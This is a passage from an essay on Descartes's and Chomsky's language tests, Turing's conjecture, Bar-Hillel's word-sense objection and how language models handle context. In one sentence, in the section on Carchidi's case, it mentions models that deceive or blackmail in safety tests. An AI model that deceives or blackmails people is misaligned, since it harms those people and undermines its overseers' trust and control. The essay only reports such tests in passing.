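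In *Large Linguistic Models* (2025), Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes set a harder test, asking several models to analyse sentences as a linguist would. They included 30 new sentences with tricky recursion so that the models could not rely on published analyses. One was "The astronomy the ancients we revere studied was not separate from astrology." OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, identified the clause inside another clause, then extended the sentence with a further layer. Earlier models did much worse. The sample is small, and being able to describe recursion is different from being able to use it in conversation. But the result is hard to explain if the model had only memorised common strings of words.

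The clearest test in 2025 of whether models could follow a rule over many steps used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a pile of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution is short and recursive. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. This takes 2^n − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models trained to reason solved small versions but failed every time by about ten disks, even when given the method. Critics replied that the test required an enormous amount of error-free copying. When they asked instead for a short program to print the moves, the same generation of models could write one for 15 disks, which need 32,767 moves. The models could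 state the rule but, like most people, could not carry it out by hand for a thousand steps.

Later that year Elliot Meyerson and colleagues got language models to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. For each move, they gave several fresh copies of a small model the strategy and the current position, and had the copies vote on the answer. An ordinary program kept track of the position between moves, so no copy needed a record of the earlier moves.

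## Fitting replies to anything that is said: Descartes and Chomsky

A machine that can produce any number of sentences may still choose one that doesn't fit what was said to it. Descartes thought that no machine could reply fittingly to whatever people said to it, though even the dullest people can. Three centuries later, Chomsky called this ability the creative aspect of language use. This objection challenges Turing's conjecture more directly than the argument from unlimited sentences does, because an interrogator can easily check whether a reply fits the question.

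### Descartes's two tests

In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes treated the human body as a machine made by God and asked how we could tell a manufactured copy from a real person. He thought we could not tell a copy of an ape from a real ape, but could recognize a copy of a person by its speech and its actions.

Descartes granted that a machine might utter words, and even words that suited what happened to it. If you touched it in one place it might ask what you wanted, and if you touched it in another it might cry out that you were hurting it. But he thought it could not arrange words in various ways to answer whatever people said in its presence. His test of action is similar. A machine might do many things as well as we do, or better, and still fail at others, because it would act from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. A clock keeps time more exactly than any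 person, but Descartes did not think this made it intelligent.

Descartes used the same tests to separate people from animals. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words but don't show that they understand them, while people who are born deaf and cannot speak invent signs. He did not count natural expressions of passion as speech, and thought a machine could imitate them.

Descartes rests both tests on the claim that a machine needs a separate arrangement of its organs for each action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion. To cope with everything in life, he wrote, a machine would need more arrangements than anyone could fit into it. If he is right about separate arrangements, conversation alone would require too many. A vocabulary of only a thousand words allows 10^30 strings of ten words. Even if one string in a trillion makes sense, that leaves 10^18 remarks,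 each needing its own arrangement.

### Cordemoy on engines and parrots

Géraud de Cordemoy, a French follower of Descartes, used speech to decide whether the human-looking bodies around him had minds. In *A Philosophical Discourse Concerning Speech*, Cordemoy (1668) resolved not to believe that they did as long as the arrangement of their organs could explain what they did. Eating, sleeping and fleeing from danger therefore proved nothing. Neither did pronouncing words, since an engine might do it. But the engine's parts would have a settled order, so the same words would always follow the first one. A parrot repeats the words people have taught it, and an echo repeats whatever it receives. Cordemoy thought that speaking means uttering other words that suit the ones just heard.

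To convince him, the other bodies would have to make signs unrelated to their physical state or their preservation. Their signs would have to agree with his own, follow on from them, and give him new ideas about what he already had in mind. He also noticed that he could agree with some of these bodies to change what a sign meant, and that some had tried to deceive him.

Carchidi quotes Cordemoy here as asking for signs unconnected with the speakers' "conversation", which makes it sound as if real speech must be independent of the exchange it belongs to. The English text of 1668 has "conservation", meaning self-preservation, which fits the surrounding discussion of food, warmth and danger. On that reading the condition is easy to meet, since a person or a chatbot can meet it by talking about Roman roads.

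### Turing's pencil

In his copy of Jefferson's lecture, Turing marked the passage on Descartes that includes the remark about the parrot, pressing his pencil so hard that the dent goes through five pages. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, points out that the passage also paraphrases both of Descartes's tests, including the claim that no automaton could respond to the sense of everything people might say to it. Turing therefore knew the language test, at least at second hand.

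Abramson concludes that the imitation game probably came from Descartes. Shieber (2004), introducing an anthology on the Turing test, likewise describes the game as a crystallization of Descartes's point about flexible speech. The pencil line is good evidence that Turing had the language test in mind, but it cannot show that he took the whole idea from Descartes. Turing's 1948 chess version came before Jefferson's lecture, so Descartes's influence may explain only why the test came to use conversation.

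Descartes called it "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough arrangements for all the occurrences of life, and Abramson applies the same qualification to the language test. In another book Descartes explained moral certainty as certainty sufficient for ordinary life, like that of people who have never visited Rome but don't doubt that it is a town in Italy. On this reading, a talking machine would count as evidence against him. Scholars disagree about how he would have responded to one. John Cottingham's interpretation implies that he would have given up the test. Keith Gunderson thought he would sooner have said that God had generously granted the inventor an extra soul. Abramson thinks even one such machine would have forced Descartes to reconsider, because its makers could copy it as often as they liked.

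### How far a universal machine answers Descartes

Descartes assumed, as Abramson reads him, that a machine always responds to the same stimulus in the same way. Turing's wheel with three positions refutes this. Given the same input, a free lever, the lamp may come on or stay dark, depending on the wheel's current position. A discrete-state machine's behaviour depends on its state as well as its input, and its state can carry traces of what has happened to it. A short programme can answer "How are you?" politely the first time and complain about the repetition the second time.

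Descartes also assumed that a finished machine could deal with only a fixed number of circumstances. But a machine doesn't need a separate arrangement for each action. There are about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers, and one short procedure can add any of them. Descartes's premise describes a machine that looks up ready-made replies in a dictionary. He was right that nobody could build a large enough dictionary, but a machine that calculates its replies doesn't need one.

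Turing's universal machine comes close to Descartes's universal instrument, since a single fixed device can do the work of any discrete-state machine. Descartes might answer that the special arrangements have only moved from the organs to the tape, because the machine still needs a programme for each task. That fairly describes Turing's 1936 machine, but Gonçalves points out that by 1950 Turing had in mind a machine that could also take on new tasks by learning, and so change its own logical structure. Descartes had not allowed for a mechanism that acquires new dispositions after it is built.

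Universality guarantees only that an ordinary computer can run a programme for conversation if one exists and is of manageable size; it doesn't supply the programme. Descartes's reason for thinking the task impossible for a machine fails, but his claim that no machine will do it remains a conjecture, opposed to Turing's.

### Three conditions at once

Chomsky gave the old observation its modern form in his book *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966). In a 2014 lecture, Chomsky, in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, called it one of the most profound insights into language and mind. He meant something that children do, and the word "creative" has nothing to do here with poetry. It refers to speech that meets three conditions together:

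- It is unbounded. No fixed list contains everything a speaker can say.
- It is stimulus-free. The situation may prompt a remark without fixing what the remark will be. Someone who sees a red chair may say "red" or "Is anyone sitting there?", start talking about a grandmother's kitchen, or say nothing.
- It is appropriate. Other people recognise that the remark suits the occasion, and might have said something like it themselves.

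Appropriateness is the hardest of these to define. It can't mean that the situation caused the remark, because then speech would not be stimulus-free. Chomsky calls it an obscure relation and has never given an exact account of it.

Simple devices can meet any one or two of the conditions.

| Speaker | Unbounded | Stimulus-free | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lift that announces each floor | no | no | yes |
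| A die that selects one of six remarks | no | yes | no |
| A talking calculator that reads out any sum | yes | no | yes |
| A programme that prints random sentences about Ann and Bob | yes | yes | no |
| A robot doorman that picks at random from five greetings | no | yes | yes |
| A person in conversation | yes | yes | yes |

The calculator can produce unlimited outputs, but the keys pressed determine which one appears. The random sentences about Ann and Bob don't depend on anyone's question, so they rarely answer one. Carchidi makes the same point about animals in *Rescuing Mind from the Machines* (2025). A fruit fly turns at random as it flies, and a cockroach runs from a puff of air along an unpredictable path. Biologists sometimes count such behaviour as a simple kind of agency, but the cockroach is still responding to the air, and neither insect does anything comparable to saying something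 that fits.

### What computability theory left alone

Once the theory of computability had explained how a finite system can produce unlimited sentences, linguists could split Descartes's problem in two, studying the system that makes the sentences available and setting aside how speakers use it. In *The Galilean Challenge* (2017), an essay in the review *Inference*, Chomsky wrote that linguists had made considerable progress on the system, while its free creative use "remains a mystery". A grammar specifies which sentences belong to English, as the rules of chess specify which moves are legal, but it does not predict what anyone will say next.

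Chess programmes choose moves, but a programmer can measure each move against the fixed goal of the game. Conversation has no such goal, and nobody has a theory of which remarks are appropriate in each circumstance of life.

Chomsky distinguishes problems, on which human minds can make progress, from mysteries, which may be beyond human understanding. In a published conversation, *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, the linguist Andrea Moro agreed that people may never understand creativity in language. This would be a limit on human science, and speech could still have ordinary causes that are too hard for us to work out. Chomsky extends the same doubt to much simpler voluntary acts, such as raising an arm.

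People can also build things they do not understand. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to know little about what went on inside it, and engineers trained today's chatbots without a theory of appropriate speech. So even if appropriate speech remains a mystery to linguists, a machine may still be able to simulate it.

Chomsky doesn't claim that machines must fail Turing's game. He treats whether machines think as a decision about how to use a word, like whether aeroplanes fly. A blog post, *Chomsky's misreading of Turing* (2013), criticizes him for making Turing sound uninterested in thinking machines. According to Shieber, Chomsky recommends treating the game as a useful replacement for the original question and not as a criterion of intelligence. Chomsky sees Descartes's tests as closer to using litmus paper to detect acid, because Descartes wanted to find out whether an object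 had a mind. In Chomsky's view, a good score in the imitation game would not explain how the mind works. Turing could accept that, since he claimed only that a machine could produce the same outward behaviour.

### From free speech to an argument against machines

Turning Chomsky's description into an argument against Turing takes two more premises:

1. Human speech is unbounded, stimulus-free and appropriate, all at once.
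2. Whatever a machine does is determined, random or a mixture of the two.
3. Nothing determined, random or mixed can be both stimulus-free and appropriate.
4. So no machine speaks as people do.

Premise 2 is true of Turing's machines almost by definition, including those with a random element. But it may be true of everything. If brains also work by some mixture of law and chance, premise 3 applies to people as well and contradicts premise 1. The argument therefore works only if human speech is neither determined nor random. Carchidi accepts that it is neither, and concludes that it is beyond the reach of present science.

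Premise 3 fails even for a very small programme. When asked to name an even number, the programme tosses a coin until tails comes up, counts the heads before that, and doubles the count. It answers 0 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 4 an eighth of the time, and so on without limit. Every answer is appropriate because doubling always gives an even number, and the request doesn't settle which answer comes out, since that depends on the coin.

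A defender of the argument can rightly say that this programme handles one request, while people handle anything. But this is Descartes's complaint about range, and mixing rules with chance doesn't prevent the range from growing. A language model does much the same with a far larger rule, since training gives fitting continuations high probability and the computer draws among them. The linguist Mark Baker argued in 2007 that judging what fits requires abduction, or inference to the best explanation, which appears to be beyond computation, so he wasn't surprised that no programme had reproduced this ability. Programmes now give fitting replies on most subjects, so either abduction is computable or fitting replies don't require it.

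The defender can also say that a coin toss is not a free choice, but this changes the meaning of "stimulus-free" from "not fixed by the situation" to "not caused by anything", which is a much larger claim about people.

Chomsky's evidence supports only the smaller claim, that the surroundings alone don't determine what people say. It comes from his 1959 review of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as a set of responses under the control of stimuli. On Skinner's account, someone who looks at a red chair and says "red" is responding to its redness, and someone who says "chair" is responding to something else about it. Chomsky objected that we identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, so the theory predicts nothing, and the supposed stimulus is no longer in the outside world but in the speaker. This is a good argument against Skinner, but it doesn't show that the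 surroundings together with memory, mood, plans and the state of the brain fail to determine what people say.

Unpredictability is weak evidence of freedom from causes, because simple mechanisms can be unpredictable. Turing described a machine in which a lamp lights when a turning wheel reaches one position, and a lever can stop the wheel. An observer who sees only the lever and the lamp cannot predict when the lamp will first light. Turing also said he had a small programme on the Manchester computer whose replies he defied anyone to predict.

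Carchidi gives two answers to the suggestion that brain states cause speech. The first is that if we call a brain state a stimulus, the word "stimulus" loses the meaning it has in psychology. That is right, but a cause doesn't have to be a stimulus. The second is that physical causes explain how a speaker puts words together but not what the words mean. That may be so, but the interrogator in Turing's test receives only the words.

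A 2026 manuscript, *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'*, adds that people who appeal to hidden complexity, as if speech were like leaves in the wind, are assuming the causes they need to find. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to know that speech is caused. Chomsky wrote in 1994 that we have little reason to believe normal behaviour is caused in any known sense. But if nobody knows either way, premise 1 in its strong form is unproven, and it is too weak a basis for arguing that machines cannot do something. The manuscript itself allows that science might one day explain ordinary speech.

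Even if people speak without causes, this would be a fact only about how they produce their words. An uncaused speaker and a well-built machine that uses randomness might type the same reply, and the interrogator could not use the argument to tell them apart.

### Are language models theories of language?

Language models revived the subject among linguists, though the dispute was at first about science rather than Turing. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that these models are genuine theories of language. He said they learn sentence structure and some meaning from raw text, without the distinction between competence and performance or the other special assumptions of Chomsky's school. He compared language to a stock market, where millions of traders following simple rules produce effects that nobody can deduce from the rules. He thought simulating such systems teaches us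 more than searching for a few elegant principles.

Kyle Mahowald and colleagues took a more cautious position in 2024. They distinguished formal competence (knowing the rules and regularities of a language) from functional competence (using language to do things in the world). Largely different brain networks handle language and other kinds of thinking, and Mahowald and colleagues warned against assuming that whatever speaks well also thinks well. They judged that language models had acquired much of formal competence but not functional competence, which they expected to require additional components or training that produces them.

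Carchidi reviews the replies from Chomsky's side. Roni Katzir objected that language models confuse how likely a sentence is with whether it is grammatical. Jordan Kodner and colleagues argued that Piantadosi had missed what needs explaining, which is how children generalise in such specific ways from limited evidence. Andrea Moro and colleagues said that models learn impossible languages, built on rules that no human language uses, as easily as real ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on such languages, and found that the models learned these languages less well than natural language. Carchidi concedes that Moro's claim may have been exaggerated, but points out that the models still learned the impossible languages to some degree.

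A similar exchange concerned judgements of grammar. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues found that three GPT models did only slightly better than chance and were inconsistent from one question to the next. Jennifer Hu and colleagues replied that the people and the models had been given different tasks. More recent results are also mixed. Carchidi cites a 2025 paper by Elliot Murphy and colleagues that concluded that OpenAI's o3 does not represent basic principles of sentence structure. Also in 2025, Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes found that its predecessor, o1, could analyse unfamiliar recursive sentences.

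Most of this doesn't bear on Turing's conjecture, since a machine could play the imitation game well and still be a poor theory of how children learn to talk. The distinction Mahowald and colleagues draw between knowing a language's grammar and being able to use the language matters more, because a system with only the grammar would soon lose the game.

### Carchidi's case against the models

Carchidi complains that both sides in this dispute had ignored the creative aspect of language use. He argues that language models fail all three of its conditions in the sense that matters.

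He says that models are controlled by stimuli, because a model always produces a likely continuation when it receives input and never decides to stay silent or to start a conversation. But this shows only that the model will reply, and Chomsky's condition was about what a speaker says. Most people also reply when asked a question. The definition allows a stimulus to elicit speech as long as it does not determine the words, so needing a prompt can't by itself disqualify a machine.

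Carchidi grants that models are unbounded in a weak sense, because they can combine words in new ways without limit. He denies that they do so to express thoughts, citing their invented facts, their unstable judgements of grammar and the differences between how they and humans learn. These may be signs of poor understanding, but they don't limit what a model can say. The stronger sense of unboundedness includes having thoughts in its definition, although thought is what Descartes meant the test to detect.

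Carchidi argues that a chatbot's replies suit the occasion only because companies trained it to please users, through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. In his view this training gives the model's speech a function, whereas human speech is appropriate without serving any fixed purpose. But children also learn from other people's approval which remarks are welcome. Carchidi could answer that a child eventually uses the skill for purposes of its own. That is a real difference, but it concerns whose purposes the speech serves, and a reply can fit the occasion equally well in either case.

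The manuscript of 2026 takes this reasoning further. It discusses an OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and argues that even if the model knew its disproof was correct, its relation to its surroundings would still be purely functional. It likewise treats models that deceive or blackmail in safety tests as malfunctioning. On this view a model is either functioning or malfunctioning, depending on whether it follows its instructions, so no behaviour could count as evidence of freedom. The view may still be correct, but it no longer provides a test that a machine could pass or fail by what it says.

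### A programme left to itself for hours

These distinctions are hardest to apply to programmes that work for long periods without supervision. Claude Code, a programming assistant made by Anthropic, runs in a loop. It gathers information, takes an action such as editing a file and checks the result, repeating until it has verified the outcome. Suppose a user asks it to find out why a piece of software is slow and then goes home. At one round a minute, it will have completed 360 rounds after six hours. By then its context window contains mostly files it chose to open, results of its own commands and notes it wrote to itself. The assistant then writes, "The delay comes from the date parser, not from the database as I assumed earlier."

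The user's request did not determine that sentence, since it mentioned neither the parser nor the database. Another run with different random draws might have examined the files in another order and reached a different conclusion, or the same one in different words. The sentence is new, it suits the situation, and the only human stimulus came six hours earlier, so it meets all three conditions as the table above defines them.

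*'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* rejects such cases on the ground that an agent's actions remain linked to an input, however much time separates them. The input could be the original request, which started the work but left almost everything in the final sentence undecided. It could also include all the notes and results in the context window. That input does determine the probabilities of the next word, but most of it comes from the model's own earlier activity, and calling it a stimulus repeats Skinner's mistake of moving the stimulus inside the speaker. A critic who accepts that memories can free a person from the present moment should accept the same of a machine's notes.

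The better objection is about where the task came from. A consultant who receives the same request may also work for six hours, but she took the job for her own reasons, and in the third hour she may decide to call her sister. The assistant's work ends when the user's request is satisfied. The manuscript considers Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, as a possible example of agents acting for themselves. Within days, the agents had written more than 120,000 posts, some of them about a new religion called Crustafarianism. But people had registered the agents and directed them to post, and a timer called a heartbeat regularly prompted them to take part.

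The manuscript is right that this was not spontaneous. But the heartbeat is the same every time and the posts differ, so the timer explains when the agents wrote but not what they wrote. The agents lacked a reason of their own for joining, which the three conditions do not mention.

An interrogator in Turing's game could test for this lack of initiative by not typing. After a while a person would probably ask whether anyone was there, but a chatbot that writes only when it receives a message would stay silent. A programmer could remove that difference by making the chatbot send a message after a set period of silence.

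## Words that change their meaning with the context

A reply can fit a question only if the person replying understands its words in the right sense, and most common words have several. People switch between senses without noticing, and often understand a word in a sense they have never met before. Critics can argue that a machine looking up every word in a list of senses would soon fall behind, because speakers keep using words in senses not on the list.

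### A winter's day

Turing gave a good example himself in his reply to Jefferson's demand for a sonnet written from real feeling. He imagined an oral examination of the kind teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". The first line of the witness's sonnet compares someone to a summer's day, and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, but the witness says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner replies that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick, who reminds the witness of Christmas, would hardly mind the comparison. The witness doubts that the examiner is serious, and explains that by "a winter's day" one means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

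By the dictionary definition, Christmas is a winter's day. The witness has to see that in a love poem "a winter's day" suggests cold and gloom, and that the examiner's counterexample is correct but teasing. Turing thought that if a machine could keep up answers like these, Jefferson would no longer dismiss it as "an easy contrivance".

Using words properly was also on Turing's list of things machines supposedly cannot do, and he remarked that people usually offered no support for such claims. Ten years later, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel offered some support for the claim about words.

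### How a word comes to have several senses

Meaning-switching takes several forms, and they ask different things of a listener.

| Kind | Example | What the listener has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated senses | a *pen* to write with, a *pen* for small children to play in | choose from a short list |
| Related senses | a *bank* as a building, a firm, or the person there who rang you | choose from a list with no clear end |
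| Metaphor and irony | "My lawyer is a shark"; "Lovely weather" in a storm | start from the usual sense and depart from it |
| Senses agreed on the spot | two removal men call a piano "the hippo" for an afternoon | remember the agreement, then drop it |
| Mistaken words | "a nice derangement of epitaphs" for "a nice arrangement of epithets" | work out which words the speaker wanted |

*Advances in the Logical Representation of Lexical Semantics* (2013) contrasts the related senses of *bank* with the unrelated bank of a river. A word can have many related senses. Soeffner (2023), in *Meaning–thinking–AI*, lists seven for the German word *Sinn*, which can mean a sense such as sight, the mind, a desire, a purpose or a direction. Soeffner also argues that machines have no *Sinn* of their own because they experience nothing. That may be right, but an interrogator at a keyboard can check only whether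 the machine takes other people's words in the right sense.

### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation and had organised a conference on it in 1952. By 1960 he thought that the field was chasing a dream. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, imagines a boy, Little John, who is looking for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." Anyone who knows English takes this to be a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same. His argument has four steps:

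1. The right sense of "pen" depends on knowledge of the world, namely that a toy box fits into a playpen and not into a writing pen.
2. Such knowledge is unlimited. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on for ever.
3. A machine has only the knowledge that people write into it, and nobody can write out a "universal encyclopedia".
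4. So no programme can choose the right sense reliably.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research on machine translation, hoped that a machine could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word if it could see enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, because authors write for them, but not for computers. He also pointed out that a programme that takes "pen" to mean the writing tool whenever "inkstand" appears nearby will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong, because there the pen is an enclosure.

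Bar-Hillel expected partial success in machine translation to mislead people. If a machine cuts the possible translations of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, the job looks nearly finished. He thought that resolving the remaining ambiguities would take many times the effort already spent, and that a few could never be resolved.

The step about unlimited knowledge is weaker than it looks because, as Bar-Hillel says, we infer all those facts about the chairs instead of storing them. One rule for comparing numbers yields the whole series, much as a few rules of grammar yield endless sentences. Finding the relevant fact is harder. Earlier, when John McCarthy presented a plan for programmes with common sense, Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with millions of facts in its memory would pick out the ones it needed as premises. *Foundations of scientific research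 (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012) reproduces the exchange. Macklovitch (1995) likewise points out that knowing the sizes of pens and boxes isn't enough, since the machine must also reason from them.

Learned systems put the third step in doubt. Nobody wrote the relative sizes of toy boxes and playpens into a language model. Training rewards whatever helps to predict the next word, and knowing what fits inside what sometimes helps. Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote that accurate automatic translation would take storage for trillions of bits, programmes that learned, or some combination of the two. This is a fair description of GPT-3, whose 175 billion adjustable numbers take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. By 1962 he had lost patience with the idea, and in *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962) he called speculation about learning machines that translate "premature"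 at best. He was right about the machines of 1962. But he claimed too much when he ruled out any "imaginable" programme, since he had imagined one himself seven years earlier.

### How context changes a word inside a language model

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3). At first, the list for "pen" is the same in every sentence. Attention, the core mechanism of the transformer design, then mixes in numbers from other words in the context window.

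The model uses each word's list to calculate three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of "pen" with the key of each word that can affect the list for "pen", and gives a larger weight to words whose keys match more closely. It then scales the weights to add up to 1, takes the weighted average of the values and uses the result to update the list for "pen".

A much simplified version needs only two numbers per word, the first for "writing tool" and the second for "enclosure". Each word's value is its own pair. "Pen" starts at (1, 1) because it could mean either, while "toy" and "box" are both (0, 1). Suppose the weights for "pen" are 0.4 on itself and 0.3 on each of the others.

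| Word | Weight | Writing tool | Enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| pen | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| toy | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| box | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| "pen" after mixing | | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The word has moved towards its "playpen" meaning. If "ink" and "paper" at (1, 0) replaced "toy" and "box", the same weights would move it to (1.0, 0.4).

This toy version would fail Bar-Hillel's test. "The box was in the pen" and "The pen was in the box" contain the same words, so a plain average treats them alike, as did the programme that relied on the inkstand. Real models avoid this problem because their lists also contain information about word order, and because they repeat the mixing many times. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 sets of attention weights in each, and every layer also contains a further network that can combine what the weights have gathered. A later layer can therefore combine the information that "pen" follows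 "in" with the information that the thing inside is a box. The model learns these combinations during training, without anyone programming them.

A model of this kind represents each use of a word as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, instead of choosing from a list of senses. A new context can give the word a point it has never had before. Bar-Hillel's objection to dictionaries therefore doesn't apply, though only experiments can show whether the model puts words at the right points.

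### Trophies and suitcases

Early results were poor. *The Box is in the Pen* (Jie He and colleagues, 2020), which takes its title from Bar-Hillel's sentence, tested whether neural translation systems could handle ambiguities that call for common sense, and found an accuracy of 60.1 per cent. One Chinese sentence in the test, quoted in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), literally describes eating up an enemy division, and the translator has to write "destroy". *Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation* (2020) reported another test, in which eleven systems averaged 72.0 per cent on 63 ambiguous words and the best reached 87.3.

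The best-known test, the Winograd schema challenge, uses pronouns, which depend on context more than almost any other words. Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 as a better measure of understanding than the Turing test, and named it after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had given an example of the kind of sentence it uses. In a Winograd schema, changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. Interpreting the pronoun takes the same knowledge as interpreting Bar-Hillel's sentence, that a large object doesn't fit inside a smaller one.

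Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recount the challenge's history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). The rules excluded pairs that a shortcut could solve. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" was unsuitable because pills can't be pregnant, and a sentence about a fast racing car was unsuitable because "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. The examiners used only one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so a programme that ignored the changed word would score 50 per cent on average, while people score about 95. Good schemas were hard to write, and Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour.

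The only contest took place in 2016, with six programmes and 60 pronoun problems, most of them from published texts. The best programme scored 58 per cent. In May 2019 a language model with extra training reached 72.5 per cent on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1 per cent.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 2011 that engineers would beat the test with clever brute force but not solve the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the test's makers, concluded that he was right. They cite a finding that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved from word associations after all. For instance, people repair roofs and remove fallen trees, so a programme can guess whether "it" means the roof or the tree. They also report that the models' scores fell considerably in 2021, when Yanai Elazar and colleagues corrected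 for such flaws, for lenient scoring and for sentences that might have leaked into the training text. This is good reason to doubt that the models of 2019 had a general grasp of sizes and motives. But Bar-Hillel was wrong to claim that no programme could ever make such choices.

### With a list of senses and without one

Models are now good at choosing a word's sense from a list. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 33,566 sentences, each containing one of 20 ambiguous words, together with the word's main senses. The best model chose correctly 97.0 per cent of the time. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) reviews similar work, including a 2025 study by Meconi and colleagues in which leading models matched systems built for the task. According to *Inspicio* (2026), the same study found that the models still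 trailed expert human annotators. The manual also reports persistent failures on rare senses, roughly where Bar-Hillel expected the difficulty to remain.

Models do worse without a list of a word's possible senses. Zhou and colleagues also showed the models two sentences containing the same word and asked whether it meant the same in both. One large model got 85.9 per cent right without a list and 95.3 per cent with one. On finer distinctions, the six models averaged 67.7 per cent without a list and 71.9 per cent with one. Many of the mistakes came from splitting senses too finely. One model treated "club" as having different meanings for a social club and for a club's governing body, where the human annotators saw one meaning, an organised group.

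It's hard to call a different count of the senses of "club" simply an error, because lexicographers also disagree about how many senses a word has. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026) tested models on sorting sentences by the sense of a shared word, without giving them a list of senses. The task is difficult partly because it has no single right answer until someone draws up that list.

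### Feeding the meter

Some philosophers think that no list of a word's meanings could ever be complete. In *The Claim of Reason* (1979), the American philosopher Stanley Cavell called extending a word to new things "projecting" it. We learn the word "feed" from cats and lions, and then feed a parking meter, or somebody's pride. We could say "put money in the meter" instead, but we would lose the connection with feeding an animal. Projection also has limits. We can feed pennies to a meter, but stuffing pennies into a monkey's mouth isn't feeding the monkey.

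Cavell thought that no book of rules fixes these limits in advance and nothing guarantees that other people will follow a new use. They usually do, because they share interests, feelings and a sense of humour.

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, went further in his 1986 essay *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*. Its title comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's play *The Rivals* who keeps using the wrong word. The audience understands her at once, although her words do not have the meaning she intends in English. Davidson explained this by distinguishing two theories. The prior theory is how the listener expects, before the conversation, to interpret the speaker. The passing theory is how the listener actually interprets the speaker on this occasion. Communication succeeds when speaker and listener arrive at the same passing theory, even if it applies to only one sentence.

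Listeners can't have learned a passing theory beforehand, because it serves for one sentence, and what they did learn beforehand isn't enough to tell them what Mrs Malaprop means. Davidson concluded that "there is no such thing as a language", if a language is a shared system that people master first and then apply. He thought listeners reach a passing theory by "wit, luck, and wisdom", and he saw no more hope of reducing this to rules than of reducing scientific discovery to rules.

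A critic of Turing could use either philosopher as follows:

1. Understanding people requires interpretations that no rules of language settle in advance.
2. A machine only follows rules that were settled in advance.
3. So a machine cannot understand people.

The word "rules" changes meaning between the first two steps, from rules that give the meaning of a word to rules that tell the machine how to pass from one state to the next. A machine can follow fixed rules of the second kind and still arrive at an interpretation that no rule of language contains. Even the toy calculation does this in a small way, since its averaging rule stays the same but gives "pen" a different position in every sentence.

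Probabilities can be used to work out what Mrs Malaprop means by "derangement of epitaphs". Suppose that at this point in the play there is 1 chance in 100 that she wants to mention an arrangement of epithets, and 1 in 100,000 that she wants to mention a derangement of epitaphs, and that a speaker like her makes this kind of slip once in 50 times. The chance that she wanted the epithets and slipped is then 1 in 5,000, which is twenty times the chance that she meant the phrase literally. These numbers are invented, but programmers have used the same calculation in spelling correctors since about 1990.

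Davidson could answer that the hard part is estimating what somebody probably wants to say, because that takes everything the listener knows about people. That's true, and no formula gets it right every time. But listeners also misunderstand each other, and a machine only has to do about as well as they do. Davidson's essay gives strong reasons to reject the idea that understanding means applying a dictionary and a grammar that both speakers already have, but it doesn't show that no mechanism could do what listeners do.

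Cavell's point about shared feelings is harder to answer in this way, because a machine has no appetite or pride. It does have a great deal of text by people who have both, and experiments would have to show whether that is enough for it to follow them when they use a word in a new way.

### Metaphors, irony and puns

In one such experiment, reported in 2024, Nicholas Ichien, Dušan Stamenković and Keith Holyoak asked GPT-4 to explain metaphors from Serbian poems in English translation. Explanations of these metaphors were unlikely to be in its training data. Judges who did not know that a machine had taken part rated its interpretations above those of college students. In the same year, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 recognised ironic remarks in short stories better than human volunteers did.

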